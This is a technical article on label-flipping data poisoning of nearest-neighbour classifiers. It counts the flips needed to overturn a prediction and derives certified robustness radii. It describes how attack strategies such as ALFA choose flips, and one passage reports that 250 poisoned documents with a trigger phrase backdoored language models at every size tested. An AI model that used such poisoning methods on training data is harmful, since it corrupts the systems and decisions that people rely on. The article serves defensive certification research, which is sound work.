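# Bounded label-flipping attacks on nearest-neighbour and other majority-vote classifiers

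## How nearest-neighbour voting works and how training labels get corrupted

A majority-vote classifier assigns an input to the class with the most votes. In the simplest kind, the k-nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN), the k training examples closest to the input each vote for their own label. A bounded label-flipping attack changes some training labels, up to a fixed number called the budget, and leaves the rest of the training data alone. For most learning methods, it is hard to work out which predictions an attack of a given size can change, because changing one label means training the model again, and the new model may give a different prediction for any input. A kNN classifier has no model to retrain, so this can largely be worked out by counting votes.

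### The voting rule

A training example consists of features, which describe it, and a label, which names its class. The features might be the brightness of each pixel in an image or the words in an email, and the email's label might be "spam" or "not spam". A test input has only features, and the classifier predicts its label.

To classify a test input, kNN measures its distance to every training example, keeps the k nearest and returns the most common label among them. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, trace the method to Fix and Hodges in 1951 and Cover and Hart in 1967. kNN can use any distance measure. Jia and colleagues add up the absolute differences between corresponding features, and test the method on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). Given good features, such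 as those a neural network has learned without labels, kNN can be about as accurate as much more elaborate classifiers.

Take k = 7, and suppose the seven nearest neighbours of some test input carry the labels A A B A A B A, in order of distance. A has five votes and B has two, so the prediction is A. The margin, meaning the winner's votes minus the runner-up's, is three. Smaller values of k would use only the front of the same list:

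| k | Labels that vote | Votes for A | Votes for B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | A A B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | A A B A A | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | A A B A A B A | 5 | 2 | 3 |

A wins at every setting, though the margin does not grow steadily. Going from five neighbours to seven adds one vote to each side. Distance decides who votes and has no further influence: the seventh neighbour counts for as much as the first. (Some variants give closer neighbours heavier votes, and for those a simple head count is not enough.)

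A tie can occur when two training examples are equally far from the input but only one can be among the k neighbours, or when two labels get equal votes. With two classes and an odd k the votes cannot tie, but with three classes seven neighbours can split 3–3–1. Jia and colleagues note that kNN implementations usually settle ties in distance at random. This makes attacks harder to study, because a prediction might then change by chance alone. They avoid the problem by fixing an order in advance for both the training examples and the labels, so that the same data always give the same prediction.

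The radius variant (rNN) gives a vote to every training example within a fixed distance of the input, instead of fixing the number of voters. If the seven neighbours above lay at distances 1 to 7, in order, a radius of 3 would admit A A B and a radius of 5 would admit A A B A A. The number of voters therefore varies from input to input. Hundreds of examples may vote in a crowded region. If no examples lie within the radius, the rule needs a default answer.

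### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means corrupting the training data so that the classifier later makes wrong predictions. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes it from evasion, in which the attacker alters the test input and leaves the training data alone. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) illustrates both with spam filtering. A spammer evades the filter by padding a message with unrelated words. An attacker poisons it by flagging legitimate mail as spam while the defender is still gathering training data, and the filter may then block legitimate mail. Evasion has to be repeated for each message, but a wrong label stays in the training set, where kNN counts it as a vote on every later input that has that training point among its neighbours.

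Poisoning can add, remove or modify training examples. A label flip is a modification that changes an existing example's label but keeps its features. NIST uses the term more loosely, for any training example that an attacker generates with a wrong label, which would include new examples. In kNN, a new example can push an old one out of the neighbourhood. A flip leaves the same neighbours voting and can change only their votes, as long as the labels were not used to compute distances or to break ties between them.

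Clean-label poisoning is the reverse of label flipping: the attacker controls the features, and someone else assigns the labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where attackers can submit any files to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods determine which files are labelled malicious. An analysis of label flips is of little use in that setting, but it suits the many cases where features are hard to tamper with and labels are easy to change.

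### Why labels are exposed

Training labels usually come from people, often a large number whom the classifier's builder has never met, while features often come straight from a device or a log.

One way to corrupt training labels is through false user reports. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, drew on the experience of Google's anti-abuse teams to describe how some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. They made at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers also write the messages, so these attackers controlled more than the labels, but anyone with enough user accounts could send the same reports about mail they had not written.

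Paid annotation is another source of corrupted labels. Xiao and colleagues thought hostile labels were inevitable on crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, because quality control was so limited. The industry has since developed long supply chains. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a count by the Dutch research centre SOMO of almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. Five large technology companies between them use at least 30 intermediaries for data work, and contracts can pass through subsidiaries in other countries. Each extra layer further separates the company that trains the model from the person who chooses the label.

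Recent reporting on OpenAI's contractors suggests how training labels can be corrupted without an outside attacker. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors were fired for using AI to do their work. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which relayed the same investigation, cited a document indicating that some projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. An anonymous contractor who had trained models for several firms admitted to choosing answers at random or picking the worst one on purpose. This is one person's account, and these workers label chatbot answers with ratings and preferences, not classes. But their labels are exposed to corruption in the same way as class labels, because the worker cannot alter the item on the screen but can attach any judgement to it.

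Biased past decisions can also corrupt labels, though less obviously. Suppose a lender trains a classifier on its old loan files, using each applicant's income and debts as features and the loan officer's decision as the label. If officers rejected some applicants they should have accepted, those labels are all wrong in the same direction, even though nobody intended an attack. A worst-case analysis still applies, but the budget is now the number of unfair decisions the lender thinks the files might contain.

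### Random errors and chosen flips

The harm from a given number of wrong labels depends heavily on where they fall. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 labels in a training set are flipped. If the flips fall at random, each neighbour of a test input has a 1% chance of carrying a flipped label, so an input's seven nearest neighbours carry 0.07 flipped labels on average. About 93% of inputs have no flipped labels among their seven neighbours, and only about one in 500 has two or more.

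An attacker can do far better with the same 100 flips. To change the prediction in the example above, it is enough to relabel all five A neighbours as B. The vote is then seven to nothing for B, and 95 flips remain for use on other inputs. (Five is more than the attacker needs.)

The figure of 0.07 also depends on errors being spread evenly over the data, and honest mistakes often are not. Annotators confuse classes that look alike, and biased decisions affect particular groups. If all 100 wrong labels belonged to one group of 500 examples, a fifth of that group's labels would be wrong. An input whose seven neighbours all came from the group would then have an average of 1.4 flipped labels among them, twenty times the earlier figure. Such errors are more concentrated than random noise but less targeted than an attack, and they cannot be detected from an overall error rate of 1%.

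Early research in this area was mostly about other classifiers. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes spam filter useless with control of only 1% of its training messages, by adding specially written emails rather than relabelling old ones. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) showed that an adversary who chose the label noise could subvert the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. It also proposed a correction to make the SVM more robust. The following year Xiao and colleagues treated the attack as the optimisation problem of finding the set of flips, within a budget, that makes the retrained SVM err most. Their algorithm, ALFA, alternates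 between fitting an SVM to the current labels and choosing flips that the new SVM fits well and the original one fits badly. The corrected SVM of 2011 was robust to random errors, but ALFA still greatly reduced its accuracy.

Xiao and colleagues compared ALFA with cruder ways of choosing the same number of labels to flip. On artificial data with 100 training examples, they flipped 20 labels and measured the error on 800 test inputs. The "nearest" strategy flips the examples closest to the boundary, as a careless labeller might, and the "furthest" strategy flips the most clear-cut ones.

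| Data and classifier | No flips | Random | Nearest | Furthest | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pattern, straight boundary | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Linear pattern, curved boundary | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Parabolic pattern, straight boundary | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Parabolic pattern, curved boundary | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

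In the first row, random flips raise the error by a tenth of a percentage point, and flips chosen by ALFA raise it by twenty points. Random flips nearly double the error in the last row, but ALFA increases it several times more in every case. Results on ten real data sets are similar. On one of them, with 200 training examples and a curved boundary, ALFA had to flip 10.9% of the labels to make the SVM no better than guessing, while random flipping had to change 31.0%.

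ALFA does not always find the best attack. With a straight boundary, the furthest-first strategy sometimes needed fewer flips. Xiao and colleagues tried an exhaustive search for the best 20 flips among 300 examples, but gave up after a month on a 12-core machine. There were more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations to check, and each required training a new SVM. For some models, the smallest number of flips can now be found without this retraining. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, a 2026 paper, calculates how much flipping each label would narrow the gap between two classes' scores, then adds up these amounts, starting with the largest, until the gap closes. The number of labels included is the fewest flips needed. The calculation is even simpler for kNN, because every neighbour's vote has the same weight.

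Voting seems to offer some protection against scattered errors. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares several classifiers with 5% to 20% of the training labels flipped. On MNIST, logistic regression, which fits a single weighted formula to all the data, lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy when 20% of the labels were flipped. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points. These are averages over the whole test set, and an attack aimed at one kind of input may not change the average much.

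*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes roughly this kind of attack on a vehicle classifier. Flipping 48 labels, 0.5% of the total, made the model misclassify 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the training examples, so even a complete failure on trucks could lower overall accuracy by at most about 3 points. If all 48 flipped labels were truck labels, the attacker changed about one in six truck labels, a much larger share than 0.5%.

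## Stating exactly what the attacker may do

The attack on the vehicle classifier showed that the overall percentage of flipped labels is a poor measure of an attacker's power. A worst-case analysis instead starts by defining exactly which changes the attacker may make.

Let X be the features of the n training examples and y the list of their n labels, each taken from q classes. The attacker cannot change X but may replace y with any list of labels that differs from it in at most r places, where r is the attacker's budget. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* uses this definition; other papers write the budget as e, m, n or K. With two classes, A and B, three examples labelled A, A, B and a budget of one, the possible label lists are AAB (no change), BAB, ABB and AAA.

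Because the attacker may use fewer than r flips, every list allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. Each prediction therefore has a certified radius, the largest r at which every allowed list still gives the same prediction. A certificate is exact if it gives this number, and valid but weaker if it gives a smaller one. Either way, it guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) points out that this is useful in practice, because one can certify a prediction for a new input whose true label is unknown.

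To count the possible datasets, suppose the attacker flips exactly m labels. There are C(n, m) ways to choose m examples out of n, and each chosen example can take any of q − 1 wrong labels. The total is

C(n, m) × (q − 1)ᵐ, summed over m = 0, 1, …, r.

For n = 1,000, q = 2 and r = 10, there are about 2.66 × 10²³ possible datasets, 99% of which have exactly ten flips. A computer checking a billion per second would need more than eight million years to check them all. With ten classes instead of two, the total is about 9.2 × 10³².

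For kNN, most of these datasets are equivalent for any single prediction. If k = 7 and there are two classes, the seven neighbours can have only 2⁷ = 128 different label patterns, whatever the attacker does to the other 993 labels.

### Goals, exposed labels and knowledge

Attackers with the same set of possible datasets can have different goals. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to cause a wrong prediction for one chosen input, such as a particular loan application. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tries to cause as many errors as possible over a whole test set. NIST classifies targeted poisoning as a violation of a system's integrity, and poisoning that makes the system unreliable for its users in general as an attack on its availability.

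A targeted attacker may also care which wrong label the classifier outputs. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) distinguishes attacks on a chosen instance from "label-targeted" attacks, which try to force a specific label. Forcing a specific label can take more flips. Suppose seven neighbours give five votes to A, two to B and none to C. Relabelling two of the A's as B is enough to make B win by four votes to three. Making C win takes three flips, which leave two votes for A, two for B and three for C. An attacker who would accept any error but can write only the label C also needs three flips. Such limits occur in practice. For example, a mail service might give its users a button for reporting spam but none for marking mail as legitimate.

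"Targeted" has another meaning in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021), where it describes a model of biased data that confines the errors to one group. The paper's running example is a hiring dataset with nine people. If any one label may be wrong, there are ten possible datasets, including the original. If the only possible error is that one Black applicant was wrongly rejected, there are three. The narrower assumption lets the analyst certify more predictions, but the certificates guarantee nothing if errors also occur outside the group.

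The analyst must also decide which labels the attacker can reach. If experts have verified 800 of 1,000 labels and the attacker can change only the other 200, up to ten flips can produce about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ datasets instead of 2.66 × 10²³. Where the verified labels lie matters more for kNN. An input with four verified A's among its seven neighbours will get the prediction A however many labels the attacker may flip, because the other three votes cannot outnumber them.

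*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) describes an attacker with this kind of partial access. The system, which detects attacks on computer networks, keeps a store of old examples and trains on them again at each update. The attacker can rewrite the store but has no access to the model's parameters, and gives every stored example a random wrong label. The paper tests "poison rates" of 1%, 5% and 10%, which are the shares of each class's training data that go into the store. At a 10% poison rate, the attacker therefore flips all of the stored labels, not a tenth of them. The attack is not a worst case, since an attacker who chose the wrong labels carefully might do more damage.

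A threat model must also specify what the attacker knows. NIST uses "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, "black-box" for one with little or none, and "gray-box" for everything between. Black-box attacks are the most practical, but NIST recommends assuming a white-box attacker for worst-case testing. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, likewise assume an adversary who knows the learning algorithm perfectly, so that the defence cannot rely on secrecy. For kNN, full knowledge means knowing the training data, k, the distance measure and the tie rule. A certificate that holds against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against one who knows less.

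What the attacker knows matters most when the learner makes random choices. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) studies a learner that trains on a small random sample of its data. Suppose an attacker has corrupted 100 of 10,000 examples and the learner draws ten. The chance that the sample contains any corrupted example is at most 10%. But an attacker who knew in advance which ten the learner would draw could corrupt all of them. A kNN classifier with a fixed order for breaking ties makes no random choices, so the attacker cannot gain this advantage.

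An attacker who has information about the defence may still not find the best attack. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) considers an attacker who relabels 1,500 of 50,000 training images, or 3%, without changing the images themselves. In one experiment the attacker also has the defender's scoring code. This attacker chooses which examples to flip but not their new labels, so the paper presents the result as a lower bound on what an informed attacker could achieve.

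The same paper is about backdoor attacks, in which the model misbehaves only when a test input contains a trigger, such as a small mark on an image. Adding the trigger changes the test input, so the attacker changes more than "labels and nothing else". The kNN analysis still applies if it is run on the input with the trigger added, because the neighbours of that input vote on its label.

### One poisoned dataset or new flips for each input

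An attacker who can choose new flips for each test input is stronger than one who must use a single poisoned dataset for all of them. Consider two correctly classified inputs that share no neighbours, each with five votes for A and two for B. Overturning either prediction takes two flips. With a budget of two, an attacker who can choose new flips for each input can overturn both predictions, so the guaranteed accuracy is zero. An attacker limited to one poisoned dataset can overturn only one, so the guaranteed accuracy is 50%.

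In symbols, let c(ỹ, x) be 1 if the classifier with labels ỹ gets input x right, and 0 otherwise. Then

average over x of [ min over ỹ of c(ỹ, x) ] ≤ min over ỹ of [ average over x of c(ỹ, x) ].

On the left, the attacker sees the input before choosing the labels, while on the right the attacker first chooses one set of labels, which then applies to every input. The left side is easier to compute because each input can be treated separately, and it is always a lower bound on the right.

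Jia and colleagues define certified accuracy by assuming a single poisoned dataset for the whole test set. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) make the same assumption for the "collective" certificates in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* because, they argue, developers usually train a model once and then use it for everything. The assumption accurately describes most indiscriminate attacks.

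Rosenfeld and colleagues instead consider an attacker who targets each test input separately. They have in mind decisions such as loans and parole, where a guarantee about average accuracy does little for the person who is refused. An applicant wants to know whether anyone could have changed *this* decision within the budget, even if the same flips could not also have harmed somebody else. This stronger attack is also literally possible in a system where someone can alter labels before one prediction and restore them afterwards.

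### Two readings of the budget

An analyst might set a budget of r for two reasons. The analyst may believe that the labels are correct today but worry that someone will change up to r of them, or may believe that up to r of them are already wrong, without knowing which. The loan files with biased decisions are an example of existing errors, as is a crowdsourced dataset labelled in part by a few dishonest workers.

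For label flips, both beliefs lead to the same calculation, because if r flips turn the clean labels into the observed ones, r flips also turn them back. The lists an attacker could produce from y are therefore the same as the lists that could have been the truth behind y, namely all those that differ from y in at most r places. If all of them give the same prediction, then no future attack within the budget can change it if y is clean, and the correct labels would have given the same prediction if y has already been attacked. *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) presents FairKNN, a method that assumes the labels already contain errors and considers every dataset that results from flipping back up to a given number of labels.

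Insertion is different, because undoing an insertion means deleting something.

| Type of change | What clean data could become | What observed data could have been |
|---|---|---|
| Flip up to r labels | Any list with up to r labels changed | The same set |
| Insert up to r examples | The data plus up to r new examples | The data minus up to r examples |
| Delete up to r examples | The data minus up to r examples | The data plus up to r missing examples |

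The number of possible datasets also depends on whether the attacker inserts or deletes examples. If features can take any numerical value, there are infinitely many ways to insert one example, but only n ways to delete one from a dataset of n. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, work through a dataset of 13 examples, of which up to two may be fake. There are 78 ways to remove two examples, 13 ways to remove one and one way to remove none, which makes 92 datasets to check.

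The answers can differ too, as a small kNN example shows. Let k = 3, and suppose the four training examples nearest to an input have the labels A A B B, in order of distance. A wins by two votes to one. Inserting a new B close to the input does not change the prediction, because the new B only replaces the old B among the three nearest examples. Deleting one A changes the prediction to B, because the three nearest labels are then A B B. The prediction is therefore safe against one future insertion. It is not safe if one of the existing examples might be a fake inserted earlier, since the clean data might have given B. A paper that claims robustness to "one poisoned example" could mean either kind of safety.

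Flips are also no longer symmetric if they can go in only one direction. Suppose biased officers turned some deserved acceptances into rejections and never did the reverse. An analyst should change observed rejections into acceptances to recover the possible clean data, but change acceptances into rejections to model the same bias in future decisions. These changes produce different sets of possible labels, and an analyst who confuses them will be checking for favouritism instead of discrimination.

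### Choosing r

Papers set the budget as either a count or a fraction of the training labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues use a fraction and round down to a whole number of flips, which can be misleading on small datasets. With 40 labels, a 1% budget rounds down to no flips, yet in their study of a small social network, one flipped label reduced a neural network's accuracy by 50%.

On very large datasets, a fraction can mislead in the other direction. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with proportionally more text for the larger models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after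 the trigger but behaved normally without it.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share an attacker needed fell about twentyfold. The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

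The figure of 250 is not a suitable budget for label flips, because these attackers inserted whole documents, controlled every word in them, and used a simple backdoor. Anthropic notes that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The result is still a reason not to assume that an attacker needs more poisoned data as the dataset grows.

If a kNN classifier keeps k at 7, four flips among the neighbours can overturn any single prediction, whether the training set has 1,000 examples or a million. Those four flips are 0.4% of the labels in the first case and 0.0004% in the second. The limit on a targeted attack should therefore be a number of flips. A fraction of the labels makes more sense for an indiscriminate attack, because the average training example is a neighbour of only k/n of the inputs, and that share shrinks as the dataset grows.

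Gao and colleagues study a related attack, in which the attacker may replace whole examples to fool the learner on one chosen input. If the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the dataset, for instance as the square root of its size, then anything learnable without an attack remains learnable, with certified predictions. If the budget grows in proportion to the dataset, the attacker can raise the expected error to 100% on some learning problems. A budget of 1% at any dataset size is therefore a very pessimistic assumption for targeted attacks, because with a million examples it lets the attacker replace 10,000 of them to fool the learner on one input.

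The best way to justify r is to find out who can write labels and how many each of them can write. Anthropic makes a similar point about web text, arguing that attackers were limited mainly by access to the training data, not by the exact number of examples they could insert. If no annotator labelled more than 150 examples and the project's manager wants to allow for two dishonest annotators, then r = 300, and anyone who disagrees can say which of the two numbers they would change. A past error rate is weaker evidence because it measures honest mistakes, not how many labels a hostile annotator could have changed.

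The effect of setting r too high depends on how r is used. In a kNN certificate, a larger r only reduces the number of predictions that the analyst can certify. Some defences build the budget into training. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) studies training language models on pairs of answers, where a flip swaps the preferred answer with the rejected one. The defender sees only the possibly corrupted data and an upper bound on the number of swaps. The defence can bias training on clean data, so an inflated bound may do harm even if nobody attacks.

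### What a worst-case bound leaves out

A prediction fails certification if even one of the allowed datasets overturns it, however unlikely that dataset is to arise by accident. Take again an input with five votes for A and two for B, in a two-class training set of 1,000 examples. Its certified radius is one, because two well-chosen flips overturn the prediction. But ten random flips have a less than one in a thousand chance of overturning it. An analyst concerned only with scattered clerical errors would learn more from that probability than from the radius.

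The budget also treats all flips as equally expensive. An attacker might change a label on a crowdsourcing platform for a few cents but have to bribe a doctor to change a diagnosis. An analyst who knows the prices could limit the attacker's total spending instead of the number of flips. But it is easy to overestimate these prices. Sabanayagam and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others showing that $60 would have been enough to poison several widely used web-scale datasets.

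Finally, the bound does not account for detection. The most damaging flips may be blatant, such as a cluster of near-identical images in which half the labels have changed, and the defender can inspect the data after the attacker has finished. Excluding flips that a filter would catch would shrink the set of possible datasets and certify more predictions, but the guarantee would then depend on the filter. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite evidence that removing or correcting suspicious labels often fails against a sufficiently powerful adversary, which is a good reason to count the flips first and treat detection as a second line of defence.

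## Counting the flips that overturn one prediction

If k, the distance measure and the tie rule are fixed, and k was chosen without using the labels, flipping labels does not change which k neighbours vote on a given test input. We then only need to count how many of those neighbours' votes the attacker must change to overturn the prediction.

### How far one flip can cut the margin

Suppose A is the current winner and C is any rival. A's lead over C is A's votes minus C's votes, and one flip can change it in only a few ways:

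| Flip | Effect on A's lead over C |
|---|---|
| From A to C | Falls by 2 |
| From A to some third label | Falls by 1 |
| From a third label to C | Falls by 1 |
| From one third label to another | None |
| From C to another label, or from a third label to A | Grows |

The margin g is the predicted class A's lead over the runner-up B, which is A's smallest lead over any class. Each flip reduces a lead by at most two votes, so after m flips A's lead over B is at least g − 2m. An attacker who relabels m neighbours from A to B reduces the lead to exactly g − 2m.

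How low the lead must go depends on the tie rule. If A wins ties, B has to be strictly ahead, so the attacker needs g − 2m < 0. If B wins ties, drawing level is enough, and the attacker needs g − 2m ≤ 0. The smallest whole numbers that satisfy these conditions are

- ⌊g/2⌋ + 1 flips if A wins ties, and
- ⌈g/2⌉ flips if B wins ties,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ rounding up. Neither number is ever larger than A's own vote count, so the attacker cannot run out of A's to relabel. The certified radius is one less than the number of flips.

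In the running example (A A B A A B A), A leads five votes to two. One flip makes the vote 4–3, and A still wins. A second makes it 3–4, and B wins. Both formulas give two flips here; they agree because the margin, three, is odd.

Now drop the seventh neighbour, so that k = 6 and the vote is 4–2. One flip makes it 3–3. If B wins ties, the prediction has changed and the certified radius is zero. If A wins ties, the attacker needs another flip and the radius is one. The tie rule matters in this way whenever the margin is even:

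| Margin | Flips needed if the winner keeps ties | Flips needed if it loses them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |

The margin is at most k, which it reaches when all the neighbours agree, so the certified radius of a kNN prediction is at most half of k. With k = 7, the radius cannot exceed three, however large and clean the training set is. A certificate against 1,000 flips needs a k of at least 2,000. Jia and colleagues use k = 5,000 by default.

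### Who wins a tie

Published definitions of kNN break ties differently. Jia and colleagues rank the labels and give a tie to the higher-ranked one. In their experiments, the ten classes are numbered 1 to 10 and the larger number wins. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* gives ties to the smaller number. Anyone who copies a formula from one paper into code that follows the other will get some radii off by one.

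Other definitions include a tie rule. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017), the labels are 0 and 1, and the classifier outputs 1 if the neighbours' labels add up to at least k/2, so label 1 wins every tie when k is even. Suppose k = 6 and a spam filter uses 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. If a message has four spam votes and two legitimate ones, overturning the prediction takes two flips, but if it has four legitimate votes and two spam ones, it takes only one. It is therefore easier to get legitimate mail blocked than to get spam through. An odd k removes this difference.

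If the classifier breaks ties by a coin toss, an attacker who ties the vote has an even chance of changing the prediction. A certificate must hold whichever way the coin lands, so it has to count a tie as a changed prediction and use ⌈g/2⌉ as the number of flips that can overturn it. An attacker who wants to be sure of success needs ⌊g/2⌋ + 1 flips.

FairKNN, from Li and colleagues, certifies a prediction against n flips only if the winner leads by more than 2n votes, which amounts to assuming that the winner loses every tie. The certificate is valid under any tie rule, but when the lead is an even number and the winner keeps ties, the prediction can withstand one more flip than FairKNN certifies.

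### Theorem 1 of Jia and colleagues

The best-known statement of the count is a theorem that Jia and colleagues prove for kNN and rNN together. Let a and b be the labels with the most and second most votes, and s_a and s_b their vote counts. The theorem guarantees that the prediction remains a as long as the number of poisoned examples is at most

⌈(s_a − s_b + I(a > b)) / 2⌉ − 1.

The term I(a > b) is 1 if a ranks above b, and so wins ties against it, and 0 otherwise. When it is 0, the expression is ⌈g/2⌉ − 1, one less than the number of flips needed when the winner loses ties. When it is 1, the expression is ⌈(g + 1)/2⌉ − 1, which equals ⌊g/2⌋ because g is a whole number. This is one less than the ⌊g/2⌋ + 1 flips needed when the winner wins ties.

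The proof covers attackers who add, remove or modify examples. Each poisoned example changes at most one voter, so e poisoned examples can take at most e votes from a and give at most e to b. This leaves a with a lead of at least s_a − s_b − 2e, which is enough to win if e is within the bound. The proof shows that the radius is at least the value the formula gives, but doesn't rule out a larger radius.

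For label flips, the missing half of the proof is short. Let m be one more than the theorem's bound. An attacker changes the labels of m neighbours from a to b. The same neighbours still vote, but a now has s_a − m votes and b has s_b + m. By the choice of m, b is either ahead of a or tied with it and favoured by the tie rule, so the prediction can no longer be a. The formula therefore gives the exact radius, and any label-flipping attacker could carry out this attack.

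When several labels share second place, b must be the one that the tie rule ranks highest, or the formula can give too large a radius. Suppose k = 5 and the votes are three for A, one for B and one for C, under a tie rule that ranks C above A and A above B. Using B as b gives a radius of ⌈(2 + 1)/2⌉ − 1 = 1. But relabelling one A neighbour as C makes the vote A 2, B 1, C 2, and C wins the tie, so the true radius is zero. Jia and colleagues' ranking selects the right label, but a program that sorts labels by votes alone may not.

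*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* avoids the problem with a formula for votes among trained models. The formula adds one vote to every rival that would win a tie against the current winner before picking the strongest rival. The radius is half the winner's remaining lead over that rival, rounded down. In the example, C counts as having two votes, so the lead is one and the radius is zero.

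When all votes count equally, changing the prediction from A to the third-place label never takes fewer flips than changing it to the runner-up, B. If the third-place label has one vote fewer than B but would win a tie with A, while B would lose one, both changes take the same number of flips.

### Making a chosen label win

So far the attacker has only wanted the prediction to stop being A. However many classes there are, the fewest flips that achieve this are the fewest that put at least one other label ahead of A. Once another label is ahead, A can't be the prediction, even if a third label has overtaken both. Every successful attack must also put some label ahead of A, because the new winner has to be ahead of it.

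An attacker who needs one particular label to win has to beat all the others at once. Li and colleagues give an example with ten neighbours, whose votes split 4, 4 and 2. Call the labels A, B and C, and suppose A wins its tie with B. Relabelling one A as B is enough to change the prediction. Making C win takes two flips, and it matters where they come from:

| Flips | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
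| None | 4 | 4 | 2 | A wins the tie |
| Two from A to C | 2 | 4 | 4 | B and C tie |
| One from A and one from B to C | 3 | 3 | 4 | C wins |

If the counts are 5, 3 and 2 instead, both flips should come from the label with five votes, which again gives 3, 3 and 4.

In general, let t be the label that the attacker wants, and let fᵢ be the number of votes that the attacker moves from rival i to t. The total number of flips is m = Σfᵢ. The attack succeeds within a budget of r if

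- sᵢ − fᵢ < s_t + m for every rival i, with ≤ in place of < where t wins ties against i,
- m ≤ r, and
- each fᵢ is a whole number between 0 and sᵢ.

Moving votes to a label other than t gains nothing, because the same flips could have gone to t. Li and colleagues pass the first two conditions, with strict inequalities, to a linear-programming solver. Such solvers normally allow fractional flips, which can mislead here. For example, if the votes are 3, 3, 3 and 2, moving a third of a vote from each leader to the fourth label would leave the leaders on 2⅔ and put the fourth label ahead on 3, but a single whole flip would only tie it with two of the leaders.

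A direct count avoids the solver. After m flips, t has s_t + m votes, so each rival may keep at most s_t + m − 1, or s_t + m if the rival would lose a tie with t. If the rivals' votes above these limits total no more than m, then m flips are enough, and any left over can come from any rival. For the 4–4–2 vote with strict inequalities, one flip gives C three votes, so A and B may keep two each. Together they are four votes over, more than one flip can remove. Two flips give C four votes and leave A and B each one over, which two flips can remove.

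Election researchers solved this problem before it came up for kNN. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2006), in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, asked how many voters someone must bribe to make a chosen candidate win. When every vote counts equally, they find the number by moving one vote at a time from any current winner to the chosen candidate until that candidate wins. On the 4–4–2 vote, this moves one vote from each leader, two in total. For kNN, the attacker should take each vote from the label the classifier would currently predict, which also handles the tie rule.

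### Radius neighbours and weighted votes

The same count works for rNN, since a flip does not move a training example into or out of the radius. The number of voters varies between inputs, so the largest possible certified radius does too. In the earlier rNN example, the attacker needs one flip at a radius of 3 and two at a radius of 5. If an input has only one voter, one flip is always enough to change the prediction. An input with no voters gets the default answer. If the default is a fixed label, no flip can change it. If the default is the most common label in the training set, it depends on labels far outside the radius.

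*Nearest Neighbors*, a page in the documentation of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, describes an option that weights each neighbour's vote in inverse proportion to its distance from the query point. Each class's vote count then becomes a sum of weights. With two classes, relabelling a winning vote of weight w cuts the winner's lead by 2w, so the best attack flips the heaviest winning votes first. No other set of m flips cuts the lead by more than the m heaviest, so this method also gives the exact number of flips needed.

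With weights of 1/distance, the running example becomes:

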